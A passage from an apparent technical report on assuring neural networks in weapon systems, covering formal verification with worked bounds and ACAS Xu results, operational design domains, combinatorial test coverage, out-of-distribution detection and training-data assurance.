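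Officials in the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office also give explanations a limited role. In *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025) say that explainability can control some risks by helping users avoid mishaps, and that failures are harder to diagnose without it. Because neural networks are unpredictable, they call for extensive validation across many scenarios, including adversarial ones. They accept explanations as an aid to confidence but do not propose them as a replacement for that testing.

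A program could add an explanation task to its tailored table and keep IP-7 for the inference code. The task might require engineers to examine maps for every serious test failure and a random sample of successes, list each suspected cue, test it directly, and record the result. If the program also wanted credit for the reviewers' judgment, it could train copies of the network with hidden cues, mix them with sound copies, and count how many defective ones the reviewers approved.

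## Mathematical proof of network properties

A test or an explanation covers one input at a time. A network verifier is a program that covers every input in a region at once. An engineer gives it the trained network f, a region X of inputs and a set Y of acceptable outputs, and it tries to prove that

for every x in X, f(x) is in Y

The verifier may find a proof or a counterexample, which is an input in X whose output falls outside Y. It may also run out of time and leave the question open. A proof gives certainty about inputs that nobody has run, which neither explanations nor coverage can provide. But it holds only for the input region and outputs the engineer specified.

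### Bounds on a two-unit network

The invented radar network is small enough to verify by hand. It scores a picture for tanks using the vehicle's echo (v), its shadow (s) and the ground clutter (c).

h₁ = max(0, 2v + 4c − 2)

h₂ = max(0, s − 2c)

score = h₁ + h₂

Suppose the weapon reports a tank whenever the score is above 1.8. A truck gives an echo between 0.4 and 0.6 and a shadow between 0.8 and 1. An engineer wants to prove that the weapon never reports this truck as a tank.

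Interval propagation sends ranges through the network instead of single values. It calculates the highest sum a unit could reach by setting every input with a positive weight to the top of its range and every input with a negative weight to the bottom. It calculates the lowest sum by doing the opposite. The table gives the results for light clutter and for a wider range of clutter.

| Step | Clutter 0.1 to 0.2 | Clutter 0.1 to 0.5 |
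|---|---|---|
| Sum in the first unit | −0.8 to 0 | −0.8 to 1.2 |
| h₁ | 0 | 0 to 1.2 |
| Sum in the second unit | 0.4 to 0.8 | −0.2 to 0.8 |
| h₂ | 0.4 to 0.8 | 0 to 0.8 |
| Score | 0.4 to 0.8 | 0 to 2.0 |

In light clutter the score can't exceed 0.8, so the proof succeeds. With the wider range the upper bound is 2.0, which is above the threshold, so the proof fails. The network is still safe there, because its highest actual score is 1.2. The bound is higher than that because it assumes a clutter of 0.5 in the first unit and 0.1 in the second, and no single picture has both.

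One remedy is to split the region. For clutter from 0.1 to 0.3 the bound falls to 1.2, and for clutter from 0.3 to 0.5 it falls to 1.6. Both are below 1.8, so together they prove the property for the whole range. This method is called branch and bound, and verifiers can also split on whether a particular unit is on or off.

Another remedy is to keep each bound as a formula in the inputs. Over the wider range, a straight line that lies above each unit's output gives

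h₁ ≤ 1.2v + 2.4c − 0.72

h₂ ≤ 0.8s − 1.6c + 0.16

score ≤ 1.2v + 0.8s + 0.8c − 0.56

Most of the terms now cancel, and the last line can be at most 1.36, which proves the property without splitting. In a deep network the bounds get looser with each layer, so a verifier usually needs splitting as well.

### ACAS Xu and Reluplex

Airliners carry a system that warns pilots of an impending collision. ACAS Xu is a version for unmanned aircraft that recommends turns. Its developers first stored the recommendations in a lookup table, but the table's size, more than 2 gigabytes, was a concern for certified avionics. They then trained 45 networks that reproduce the table in less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 units in six layers. It takes five numbers (the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds) and scores five options: no turn, or a weak or strong turn to either side.

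Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, verified these networks when dedicated tools could handle only 10 to 20 units in a single layer. They proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. A simple method may have to try 2³⁰⁰ combinations of on and off units. Their verifier, Reluplex, extends a standard method for solving linear inequalities. It temporarily allows a unit's output not to match its sum, then repairs the mismatch, and splits into "on" and "off" cases only if the same unit keeps needing repair. Splitting on about a tenth of the units was often enough to settle the rest.

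They checked ten properties, some on many of the networks and some on only one. The table gives five of them.

| Property | Networks | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a distant, much slower intruder, the score for "no turn" stays below a fixed limit | 45 | 41 proved, 4 timed out | 110 hours |
| In similar conditions, "no turn" is never the worst option | 36 | 1 proved, 35 counterexamples | 23 hours |
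| With an intruder directly ahead, the advice is never "no turn" (one of two such properties) | 42 | All proved | 8 hours |
| With a near intruder approaching from the left, the advice is "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
| With a large vertical separation after "weak left", the advice is "no turn" or "weak left" | 1 | Counterexample | 11 hours |

Over all ten properties there were 130 proofs, 36 counterexamples and 5 timeouts, and the completed runs took about ten days of computing.

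The 35 counterexamples to the second property were acceptable. The networks tend to repeat their previous advice, so they may rank "no turn" last even when the intruder is far away. The property was faulty, and a review of requirements could have caught this. The counterexample in the last row showed a real fault in the network, which disagreed with the lookup table. Simulations had already suggested this, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

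For these networks, unlike for target recognition, the lookup table already defined the right answer. The inputs were also quantities such as distance and speed, so an engineer could write "near and approaching from the left" as five ranges of numbers.

### The 2026 competition

Researchers have compared verifiers in an annual competition since 2020. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reported 8 teams and 16 main benchmarks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reported 13 tools and 24 main benchmarks, with 3,373 questions about 467 networks. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, combines bounds written as formulas with branch and bound. It settled 3,164 questions, or 94 percent, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples.

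Three tools settled all 186 questions about ACAS Xu, with a limit of 116 seconds per question. Results on images were more mixed, and the table shows the winner's image results.

| Benchmark | Inputs | Proved | Counterexamples | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 400–800 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Small photographs, 100 classes | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
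| Larger photographs, 200 classes | 9,408 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Simplified object detector | 8,112 | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| Small vision transformers | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs | 2,700–12,000 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

No tool proved any property of the traffic-sign networks, which are closer to target recognition than most of the other networks. The winning tool proved all 18 properties of a photograph classifier with 138 million weights, so size alone does not explain the failure. Some of those 18 properties covered changes to only one pixel.

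The percentages are a poor guide to how often a verifier would succeed on a random picture, because the people who propose benchmarks often remove easy cases. A better guide is certified accuracy, the share of test pictures that a network classifies correctly and for which a verifier proves that no small change alters the answer. One network trained to be easy to verify classified 83.5 percent of small color photographs correctly and had a certified accuracy of 66.0 percent when each pixel could change by 2 steps out of 255. For a similar network and changes of 8 steps, the figures were 57.2 and 35.5 percent. Ordinary classifiers get well over 90 percent of the same photographs right, so a program may have to give up much accuracy to obtain its proofs.

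The National Academies judged in 2025 that verification was "orders of magnitude behind" the best perception models, noting that researchers measured progress on datasets of small images. All four datasets they named are still in the 2026 competition. The Academies consider it infeasible to extend current methods to foundation models, the very large networks that developers adapt to many tasks.

### Errors in the verifiers

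Verifiers are programs and have bugs too. The competition deducts 150 points for a wrong answer and awards 10 for a right one, but eight of the 13 tools still gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The winner gave one such answer, on a benchmark with deliberately hidden counterexamples. The last-place tool gave 955, partly because of a late bug in how it reported counterexamples.

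False proofs are harder to catch than false counterexamples, which anyone can check by running the network. The tool ACT claimed proofs for all 200 questions about vision transformers, compared with 123 for the winner. ACT may have been better at this task, although it settled only 49 of 200 questions about small photographs with 100 classes. The benchmark's designers had removed pictures with known counterexamples, and they warn that the remaining questions may not reveal unsound tools.

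A weapon program should therefore require evidence that the verifier itself is reliable. It could run two unrelated verifiers and include questions with known answers. Ladner and colleagues name as a long-term goal requiring each tool to produce a proof that separate software can check.

### Friendly vehicles and regions of pixels

"Never classify a friendly vehicle as hostile" has the right form for a proof, where X is the set of all pictures of friendly vehicles and Y is every answer except "hostile". But the specification is again missing, because a picture is a list of thousands of brightness values and nobody can write down which lists show a friendly vehicle. A formula that did so would be a perfect recognizer, and the weapon could use it in place of the network.

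Verifiers use a much smaller region instead. They take a chosen picture x₀ and a limit ε, and try to prove that the network gives the same answer for every picture x with

|xᵢ − x₀ᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i

A network is locally robust at a point if changing each input by no more than a set limit never changes the network's decision. On one ACAS Xu network, Katz and colleagues proved robustness at one point for a limit of 0.025 but found a counterexample for 0.05. Proofs can also take far longer for larger limits. At another point, the proof took 6 seconds for a limit of 0.01 and about four hours for 0.1.

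For a picture of a friendly truck, such a proof shows that neither sensor noise within the limit nor an attacker restricted to changes of that size can alter the network's answer. No number of test pictures could establish this. But the definition requires only that the answer stay the same, so a network that calls everything hostile is locally robust at every picture. The engineer must therefore also use an ordinary test to check that the answer for x₀ is correct.

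The proof also covers only the pictures inside its region. If the truck moves sideways by one pixel, the pixels along its outline may change by far more than ε, which puts the new picture outside the region even though a person would hardly notice the difference. A turned turret, mud or a different background puts the picture further outside. The bear detector that relied on snow could be locally robust around every snowy picture in its test set and still fail when the background is grass.

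Some benchmarks use regions with a physical meaning. One covers every picture an indoor camera could take while moving slightly, and the winner settled 99 of 100 questions about it. The movements were only on the order of 0.01 millimeters or 0.00025 degrees.

A more promising approach puts a second network, a generator, in front of the classifier. In one benchmark, the generator turns five numbers (a distance and four settings for the surroundings) into a picture of a vehicle at that distance. The verifier works with ranges of these five numbers instead of thousands of pixels, and the two leading tools settled 20 of 21 questions. The National Academies suggest using generators this way for conditions such as weather, which simple changes to pixels often can't describe. A weapon program could try to prove that the classifier keeps labeling a friendly truck as friendly across a range of rain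 and viewing angles. The proof would cover only pictures the generator can produce, so the program would still need tests to show that these resemble images from the weapon's camera.

Proving robustness for all inputs at once would avoid the need to choose which pictures to check. Katz and colleagues tried this by comparing two copies of a network on slightly different inputs, but succeeded only on small networks. The goal itself is doubtful for recognition, because some pictures must lie on the boundary between "friendly" and "hostile", where a tiny change ought to alter the answer.

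### Real numbers and computer arithmetic

Many verifiers treat a network's arithmetic as exact, but a weapon's processor rounds after almost every step, so the order of the steps can change the result. In the usual 32-bit format, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0 from left to right, but 1 if the processor does the subtraction first. Two correct programs can therefore compute slightly different scores from the same weights.

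The competition's organizers allow for this by running each counterexample through a fixed version of standard software and not penalizing one that misses the output condition by 0.0001 or less. They acknowledge that results very close to the limit may still depend on the details of the calculation. The verifier's own arithmetic can also be inexact. Reluplex monitored its rounding error and corrected it when it grew too large, but Katz and colleagues did not claim that this guaranteed a correct result. The developers of PyRAT, which came third in the 2026 competition, say that its proofs account for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor.

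An engineer can allow for small rounding errors by proving a stricter limit than required, for instance that a score stays below 1.79 when the threshold is 1.8, and showing that rounding in the weapon can't raise the score by more than 0.01. Converting the weights to 8-bit integers is a larger change, because it produces a different network. ECSS's *Machine learning handbook* (2024), written for European space projects, recommends repeating the evaluation and tests on a converted network. Any proof must also be redone for the converted network.

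### Rigor tasks that proof can replace

The value of a proof depends mainly on whether engineers can write the requirement as numbers. The entries below are judgments about what a completed proof would contribute to the code-level tasks.

| Purpose of the task | Control network with a few inputs | Image recognition network |
|---|---|---|
| Keep outputs in range (part of DP-12) | Yes, for all permitted inputs | Of little use, since a wrong label is still in range |
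| Handle abnormal inputs (part of TP-12) | Yes, if engineers can state their ranges | Only for simple cases, such as a blank picture |
| Confirm that the function meets its requirements (IP-7) | Yes, for each requirement stated as ranges | Only near chosen pictures |
| Find behavior that no test has exercised (TP-7) | Yes, for the properties proved | No |
| Find functions that nobody requested (DP-12, IP-7) | Only if they violate a stated property | No |

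A blank picture is one of the few image conditions that an engineer can define exactly as a range of pixel values. The engineer can let every pixel vary between 0 and 5 out of 255, to allow for sensor noise, and try to prove that the seeker never recognizes anyone in such a picture. Ordinary code could also reject the picture, and for a simple output limit, a line of code that caps the value takes less work than a proof and is easier to review. Proof is most useful when the right output depends on the inputs, as it does in ACAS Xu.

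A proof can also cover a controller together with the vehicle it steers. One benchmark has 80 questions about whether a small drone's controller is stable within a given region, and two tools settled all of them. In those proofs, a neural network approximates the drone's motion, so flight tests would have to show that the approximation is good enough.

The ECSS handbook is more cautious than the competition results might suggest. It says that verification becomes difficult for any non-trivial network, and advises engineers to confirm the conclusions by sampling. It excludes the most critical category of space software, so it offers no precedent for using proof at LOR-1.

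A program that uses mathematical proof should record the input region, the property, the exact weights, the number format and the verifier version. It should also count every timeout as an incomplete task, because a counterexample may still exist.

The delivery robot's network for adjusting speed and direction is a better candidate for proof than the seeker. It probably has few inputs, and engineers could state requirements such as "never speed up when the other robot is behind". But each real-time update invalidates the earlier proof. Even at two minutes per property, the robot would have to keep using the old weights until the verifier had finished checking the new ones.

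## The operational design domain of a weapon's network

A proof covers only the inputs that engineers specify, and test results are similarly limited to the conditions tested. If the delivery robot's seeker picks out its recipient in 990 of 1,000 encounters on dry afternoons, engineers still don't know how well it works in fog. An operational design domain (ODD) is the stated set of conditions for which developers design a system and claim their evidence holds.

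The term "operational design domain" comes from automated driving. SAE J3016, the standard that defines the levels of driving automation, uses it for the conditions for which developers specifically design a driving feature. These include weather, geography, time of day, and the presence or absence of particular traffic or road features. ISO 34503, published in 2023, provides a structure for describing these conditions, grouping them into scenery (such as road types and junctions), environmental conditions (such as rain and light) and dynamic elements (such as other traffic and the vehicle's own speed). A developer who limits a shuttle bus to one mapped route in daylight needs no evidence of how it performs on highways at night.

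EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, uses "operational design domain" (ODD) for the single component that contains machine learning, and "operational domain" for the whole system. Developers use the component's ODD to manage their data. Werner and Christensen (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, point out that developers have no further guidance on how to define either domain, and propose tables for both. Werner (2025), in *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI Based Applications Compatible to Future EASA Regulations*, had already based such tables on ISO 34503.

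The component level matters for a weapon because the network receives pixels rather than distances. Suppose the robot must recognize people from 5 to 50 meters away, and each pixel of its camera spans half a milliradian. A person 1.75 meters tall is then 70 pixels high at 50 meters and 700 pixels high at 5 meters, so the seeker's ODD runs from 70 to 700 pixels. If the program switches to a camera with half the resolution, the same person at 50 meters is only 35 pixels high, which puts the seeker outside its ODD even though the robot is still within its own. According to *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (2023), engineers understand this step from system to learned component less well than the equivalent steps in conventional aircraft development.

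### Domain, environment, mission and data

An ODD is easy to confuse with three other sets of conditions. The table uses invented limits on rain to separate them.

| Set of conditions | Who determines it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Operational design domain | The developer, with the approval of safety authorities | Up to 2.5 mm an hour |
| Intended operational environment | The weapon's users, when they write the requirement | A city with storms of over 20 mm an hour |
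| Conditions of use | The commander, for one mission | No delivery today if the forecast is for rain |
| Range of the training data | The developer, by collecting or simulating pictures | Real pictures up to 1 mm an hour, synthetic ones up to 5 |

Here the environment is larger than the ODD, so the robot can't work on every day its users want it to. A program that hid this by copying the requirement into the ODD would be claiming evidence it doesn't have. The real pictures also don't cover the ODD up to its limit, which is a problem for data assurance to address.

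A commander can narrow the domain but has no evidence to support using the weapon outside it. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in weapon systems* (Directive 3000.09) requires weapons to complete engagements within a time frame, an area and other constraints consistent with the commander's intentions or, if they cannot, to stop or obtain operator input. Those limits concern what the commander wants the weapon to do. An engagement confined to one hour on a single street could meet the limits on time and area even if the hour fell after dark and the network had been tested only on daylight pictures.

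### The domain in the safety argument

The ODD narrows the claim "the seeker recognizes the target" to "the seeker recognizes the target under these conditions". Developers can use the narrower claim to decide which images to collect, testers can use it to decide which conditions to test, and operators can use it to know when they must not use the weapon.

In the process that McDermid and colleagues describe, the safety case has to show that the operational design domain (ODD) includes every element of the surroundings that may affect safety and describes each in enough detail. Omitting rain would leave the ODD incomplete, and listing only "bad weather" would leave it too vague to test. EASA's guidance similarly requires applicants to demonstrate completeness. Stefani (2026) sees a fundamental gap between an abstract ODD, which is often just a list, and a practical demonstration that tests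 have covered it.

Writing an ODD does not lower the seeker's criticality index, so the seeker stays at LOR-1. A wrong delivery is as harmful in light rain as in a storm, and the network still acts alone. The ODD only sets the conditions that the LOR-1 evidence has to cover.

### A domain for the seeker

The following ODD has seven parameters, with invented limits.

| Parameter | Bins | Number of bins |
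|---|---|---|
| Range | 5–15, 15–30 or 30–50 m | 3 |
| Aspect angle | Left or right profile, each 0–15° or 15–30° from an exact side view | 4 |
| Light | Sun, overcast, dusk or street lighting | 4 |
| Weather | Dry, rain up to 2.5 mm an hour, or mist with at least 500 m visibility | 3 |
| Background | Plain wall, shopfronts, traffic or trees | 4 |
| Occlusion | Up to 10%, 10–30% or 30–50% of the person hidden | 3 |
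| Look-alikes in view | None, one, or two or more | 3 |

Snow, unlit streets and a recipient who faces the camera are all outside this domain.

Engineers have to divide continuous quantities such as range into bins before they can count combinations. Binning assumes that the seeker behaves much the same throughout each bin, and engineers should check that assumption. A sudden loss of accuracy at 45 meters could go unnoticed if most of the pictures in the last bin came from 35 meters.

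The seven parameters give

3 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 4 × 3 × 3 = 5,184 combinations

At 100 encounters per combination, the program would need 518,400 encounters. It could drop combinations that can't occur, but it would have to justify each omission.

### Pairwise coverage

Combinatorial coverage reduces the number of tests by looking at only a few parameters at a time. For combinations of t parameters, it is

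t-way coverage = t-way combinations that appear in the test set ÷ all valid t-way combinations

Pairwise coverage sets t to 2. "Dusk and rain" is one pair, and "dusk and one look-alike" is another. Each picture falls into one bin for each of the seven parameters and so covers 21 pairs, which means a small test set can cover every pair.

| What the tests must cover | Combinations | Tests needed, at least |
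|---|---|---|
| Every pair | 246 | 16 |
| Every triple | 1,396 | 64 |
| All seven parameters together | 5,184 | 5,184 |

Covering all pairs takes at least 16 tests, because light and background have four bins each and each of their 16 pairs needs its own test. A tool that builds such test sets would probably need a few more.

Pairwise testing greatly reduces the number of tests, but it can also miss many combinations of three conditions. Suppose the seeker fails only when one look-alike stands in rain at dusk. A pairwise set includes each pair of these conditions, but the pairs may be in three separate tests, so the set can miss the failure. Light, weather and look-alikes form 36 triples, so a set of 20 tests misses at least 16 of them.

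The usual defense of pairwise testing comes from ordinary software. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) reports that a limited number of interactions among components cause nearly all failures in such software. This probably doesn't carry over to image networks. The Pentagon-funded paper *Combinatorial Testing Applications for Artificial Intelligence Metacognition* (Lanus and Freeman, 2025) notes that a task in which one feature predicts the answer generally doesn't need AI. Networks handle the tasks that depend on combinations of features, and those combinations can involve more than two.

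A pair of conditions also counts as covered after a single picture, and one success gives almost no information about the failure rate. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, considers the results of combinatorial testing invalid for AI unless testers also know how often each condition occurs.

Even so, pairwise coverage is an easy way to find gaps. Lanus and Freeman tested models on aerial pictures of planes from two parts of California. A model trained on Southern California lost accuracy on pictures from Northern California, but a model trained on the north lost none on pictures from the south, even though the southern data set was larger. A likely reason, given in slides from a workshop at the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, is that 12 percent of the pairs in the northern pictures never appeared in the southern ones, while only 2 percent of the pairs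 in the southern pictures were missing from the northern ones. This is only one comparison, but a weapon program could easily make the same one between its training data and pictures from a new theater.

Engineers can also test which parameters belong in the domain. Lanus and Freeman describe a method that leaves one combination out of the training data, trains a new model, and compares its results on test pictures with and without that combination. For aircraft in satellite pictures, resolution, landscape type and hour of day affected both precision (the share of detections that are correct) and recall (the share of aircraft the model finds). Season affected only recall, and the satellite's maximum viewing angle affected neither. A program could use such results to drop a parameter from the count, but it would have to train many extra models.

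### Enemies, decoys and new vehicles

An enemy can deliberately create conditions outside a weapon's ODD, whereas the weather doesn't respond to the limits of a car's ODD. If the weapon's ODD excludes fog, an enemy who learns this can make smoke. If it excludes targets that are more than half hidden, the enemy can park vehicles under trees. Keeping the limits secret delays this only until the enemy infers them from when the weapon doesn't attack.

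The effect on safety depends on whether the weapon can detect that it has left its domain. A weapon that detects the smoke and holds its fire has failed militarily, but it hasn't caused a mishap. A weapon that doesn't detect the smoke may attack the wrong object under conditions for which its developers have no evidence. A narrow domain is easier to support with evidence but easier for an enemy to exploit, so military users will probably press for a wider one.

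Decoys are a harder problem because they can fall within every listed limit. A shop-window dummy with the recipient's profile, standing 20 meters away on a dry afternoon, fits all seven rows of the table. The developer could add a row for decoys, but its bins would cover only the kinds someone had already thought of, and the same is true of camouflage patterns. Excluding decoys from the domain wouldn't help either, since the robot would have to recognize the dummy to obey the exclusion.

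For a weapon that classifies vehicles, the ODD also has to list vehicle types. An ordinary classifier trained on eight types gives every input one of those eight labels, so it might label a new model of ambulance a troop carrier. Configuration control would not detect this because neither the weights nor the code has changed. Someone has to watch for new vehicles in the area and suspend use of the weapon until testers have tried the network on them.

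An ODD can also omit a parameter that nobody thought to list. The seeker's table has no row for clothing, although a hooded winter coat changes a person's profile. A test set could reach 100 percent pairwise coverage without a single coat. If the developer then added three clothing bins, the number of pairs would rise from 246 to 318. If all the existing pictures showed summer clothes, coverage would fall to 85 percent, although neither the tests nor the seeker had changed. The construction worker in the SMIRK tests exposed the same kind of omission. The National Academies describe anticipating novelty as a key challenge for designers of systems that operate in open worlds.

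### Detecting inputs outside the domain

McDermid and colleagues consider it unrealistic to assume that an autonomous system always stays inside its domain, so their process has a separate phase for keeping it safe outside. A related objective from the Safety Critical Systems Club (2022), a British professional network, is that the system should tolerate operational inputs that are inconsistent with its training inputs. Both depend partly on detecting when the operating conditions or inputs have changed.

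Out-of-distribution detection is the use of software to judge whether an input differs from the training data. The simplest method converts the network's scores into probabilities:

probability of class i = e^(score i) ÷ sum of e^(score) over all classes

Scores of 4, 1 and 0 give the top class a probability of 94 percent. Scores of 1.2, 1 and 0.8 give it only 40 percent, so the software could reject that picture as unfamiliar. But a network can also give a wrong class a high probability, and the new ambulance might well score 4 as a troop carrier.

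Other methods, such as surprise adequacy, compare the activity of the network's units with their activity in training. The second network in SMIRK's monitor learns to compress and rebuild training pictures, and the monitor rejects any picture that this network rebuilds badly.

OpenOOD, a public benchmark whose version 1.5 appeared in 2023, compares such detectors on a photograph classifier with 1,000 classes. Its main measure is the chance that a detector rates a random unfamiliar picture as more abnormal than a random familiar one, which would be 50 percent for guessing.

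| Detector | Unfamiliar objects that resemble familiar ones | Clearly different pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 76% | 85% |
| ASH, which removes much of the network's internal activity before scoring | 78% | 96% |

Even ASH ranks about 22 in 100 pairs wrongly when the unfamiliar objects resemble familiar ones, as decoys and new vehicle types do. Detectors did even worse when they had to accept pictures of familiar objects in altered conditions, such as blur. A weapon whose domain includes rain and dusk needs a detector that can do this. These figures come from everyday photographs, so a program would have to measure the rates for its own sensor. In 2025 the National Academies still listed benchmarks for detecting novelty and changes of operational domain among the needs of safety-critical machine learning.

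A low error rate on such a benchmark would not show that a detector can enforce the ODD, because the detector compares pictures with the training data, not with the written limits. SMIRK's monitor, for example, often blocked the construction worker even though he was inside the domain. A detector could also accept a picture from outside the domain. Rain at 3 millimeters an hour is outside the seeker's domain, but a picture of it may closely resemble the training data.

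A limit such as "light rain" is easy to write down but hard for a camera to detect. US weather observers call rain light up to about 2.5 millimeters an hour. A gauge needs time to measure that rate, while a camera image captures only a moment. The image may show drops on the lens, wet pavement, and reduced contrast, which mist or dirt could also cause. It looks no different at 2.4 millimeters an hour than at 2.6. Rain also obscures distant objects more than near ones, so the same rain may obscure a person at 50 meters and hardly matter at 10.

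For each limit, the developer should therefore state how the robot or its operator will check it.

| Limit | Possible check | Does the check depend on recognizing people? |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Light meter | No |
| Weather | Forecast and rain sensor | No |
| Background | Map, except for traffic | No, for fixed features |
| Range | Range sensor | Yes, to select the person to measure |
| Aspect angle and occlusion | Analysis of the picture | Yes |
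| Look-alikes | Analysis of the picture | Yes, and it is nearly the seeker's own task |

Independent equipment can enforce the limits on light and weather fairly well, especially with a margin, such as forbidding launch when forecast precipitation is above 1 millimeter an hour. The limit on look-alikes matters most for preventing wrong deliveries, and it is the hardest to check without trusting another recognition network. A monitor's response to a problem should depend on how much the network controls.

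### Whether a domain can hold in combat

US defense guidance from 2025 calls for parts of an ODD but does not prescribe a complete one. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) warns that test teams will struggle to generalize from particular tests. It recommends involving them early, including in the concept of employment, which describes how forces will use the system. In its guidebook on autonomous systems, the Department of Defense (2025) acknowledges that requirements for autonomous behavior are often too broad, too narrow, incomplete or untestable. Pomales (2025), in *Measuring AIES Trustworthiness*, advises programs to specify how the system operates outside its AI model's safe bounds.

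The most direct proposal is for command and control, the work of planning and directing forces. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) suggests a "bounded mission envelope", in which commanders trust an AI agent only for a stated role and context. Testers would sample the declared conditions and report coverage against them. The idea comes from automated driving, and the paper names two obstacles to transferring it. Developers can define a driving domain by weather, road class and speed, but the conditions of a contested military setting are harder to list, and they include an adversary. The paper covers agents that plan and use software tools, whose inputs are more varied than a seeker's images, so listing the conditions may be somewhat easier for a seeker, but the adversary is just as much of a problem.

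The strongest doubts concern the use of these networks in less controlled settings. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report by the American advocacy group ARI, argues that machine-learning systems behave unpredictably outside their training conditions. It objects to the spread of autonomous targeting from constrained air defense to cities and ground operations, although it accepts there is a serious case for military autonomy. The Department of Defense has described a problem that would remain even with a well-written domain. Engineers can comprehensively test a complex system only if they can describe its performance well enough to interpolate between test points, and machine learning has no underlying theory to support that.

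Richard and colleagues defend the idea modestly, arguing that the record does not support broad claims about a system but that narrow ones remain possible if test methods mature. This seems right for a ship's defenses against missiles over open water, where there are few backgrounds and radar can measure range and speed directly. It is much less convincing for street fighting, where the enemy and civilians change the conditions after the developer has written them down. A program could still define a domain for a city, but the weapon would probably spend much of its time outside that domain.

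A combat domain would also have to expire. Richard and colleagues recommend defining the conditions under which evidence expires. The *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, a bill that Senator Schiff introduced in the U.S. Senate in June, would require the Pentagon to monitor each weapon for changes in its operational environment that call for more testing or legal review. It would also limit engagements by time, area and set of targets, but its design requirements mention neither weather nor light. For the delivery robot, even the first cold week of autumn could call for more testing, because people on the route would put on hooded coats.

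## Assuring training and test data for target recognition

An operational design domain lists the conditions in which a network must work, but the network learns what to do in them from its training data. Data assurance is the evidence that training and test data are correct, representative, independent of each other and traceable to their origin. The argument for using it in place of code review is that the data determine what the network does, so engineers should review the data as closely as they once reviewed source code.

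### How far data resemble source code

In one sense the comparison is exact. Training is a calculation of the form

weights = T(data, settings)

where T is the training program and the settings include the arrangement of the layers and the random starting weights. If T and the settings stay fixed, the data determine the weights, and the weights determine the answer to every picture. The data then take the place of source code, and T takes the place of the compiler.

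Reviewers can't check training data the way they check code. They can work out what a line of code will do, but they can't tell from a picture labeled "tank" which rule a network will learn, because many different rules would give that picture the right label.

Suppose a program has 1,000 radar pictures of tanks, all on grass, and 1,000 of trucks, all on sand. Let v be +1 for a tank and −1 for a truck. Let g be +2 for grass and −2 for sand, because the ground fills more of the picture and gives a stronger signal. A very simple network calculates

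score = a × v + b × g

and training adjusts a and b to bring the score to +1 for tanks and −1 for trucks. Any weights with a + 2b = 1 fit all 2,000 pictures perfectly. Standard training that starts with both weights at zero changes b twice as fast as a, because the ground signal is twice as strong, and it stops at a = 0.2 and b = 0.4. A tank on sand then scores 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, and the network calls it a truck.

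Every label in this set is correct, so checking all 2,000 records one by one would find nothing wrong. The fault shows only in a table of vehicles against ground. If the developer adds tanks on sand and trucks on grass, the only perfect fit is a = 1 and b = 0, which ignores the ground. A review of the data can therefore find and remove opportunities to learn a wrong rule, but engineers still have to test the trained network because the review can't show which rule it has learned.

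### Seven properties to check

The table gives a check and an invented acceptance measure for each property that a program should show. Matching the properties to tasks in the Implementation Guide is a matter of judgment.

| Property | Check | Acceptance measure | Task it would stand in for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance: the data resemble what the weapon's sensor will deliver | Compare sensor, resolution and viewing angle with those in the operational design domain | No unexplained difference | DP-12, whether each statement serves its objective |
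| Completeness: the data cover the domain | Count separate scenes for each class in each condition | At least 30 scenes in every valid pair of class and condition | TP-12, whether tests cover every requirement |
| Balance: nothing but the target predicts the label | Train a network on backgrounds alone | Accuracy within 5 points of guessing | IP-7, the search for unintended functionality |
| Label accuracy | Have a second team relabel a random sample | Under 0.1% wrong in test data, 1% in training data | IP-7, whether the code is correct |
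| Independence of training and test data | Look for vehicles, sites and flights that appear in both | None shared | TP-10, whether each requirement has a real test |
| Provenance: a known origin for every record | Trace each picture to its sensor, flight, labeler and edits | 100% traced | IP-8, links from code to requirements |
| Protection against tampering | Recalculate each file's checksum before training | All match, and two people approved each change | IP-7, protection of variables and files |

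The checks on provenance and tampering carry over from ordinary software almost unchanged, because they concern files. The first four checks are weaker than the code-level tasks beside them. For example, completing IP-7 on ordinary code establishes what the code does, but the balance check establishes only that one kind of shortcut was probably not available to the network.

### The Air Force's missile recognizer

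In 2021, Maj. Gen. Daniel Simpson, a senior Air Force intelligence official, described an experimental targeting model that had received the wrong data, as reported in Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. The model first worked with a sensor that looked for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. It then received data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly above. Simpson said the model was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time" but was 90 percent confident.

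The 90 percent was the model's confidence in its own answers, so the figures do not show a drop in accuracy from 90 to 25 percent. Defense One gives no accuracy for the first view and reports only that the model performed well when conditions were perfect. The article calls the change a "subtle tweak", but the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed, and any of them could have caused the failure.

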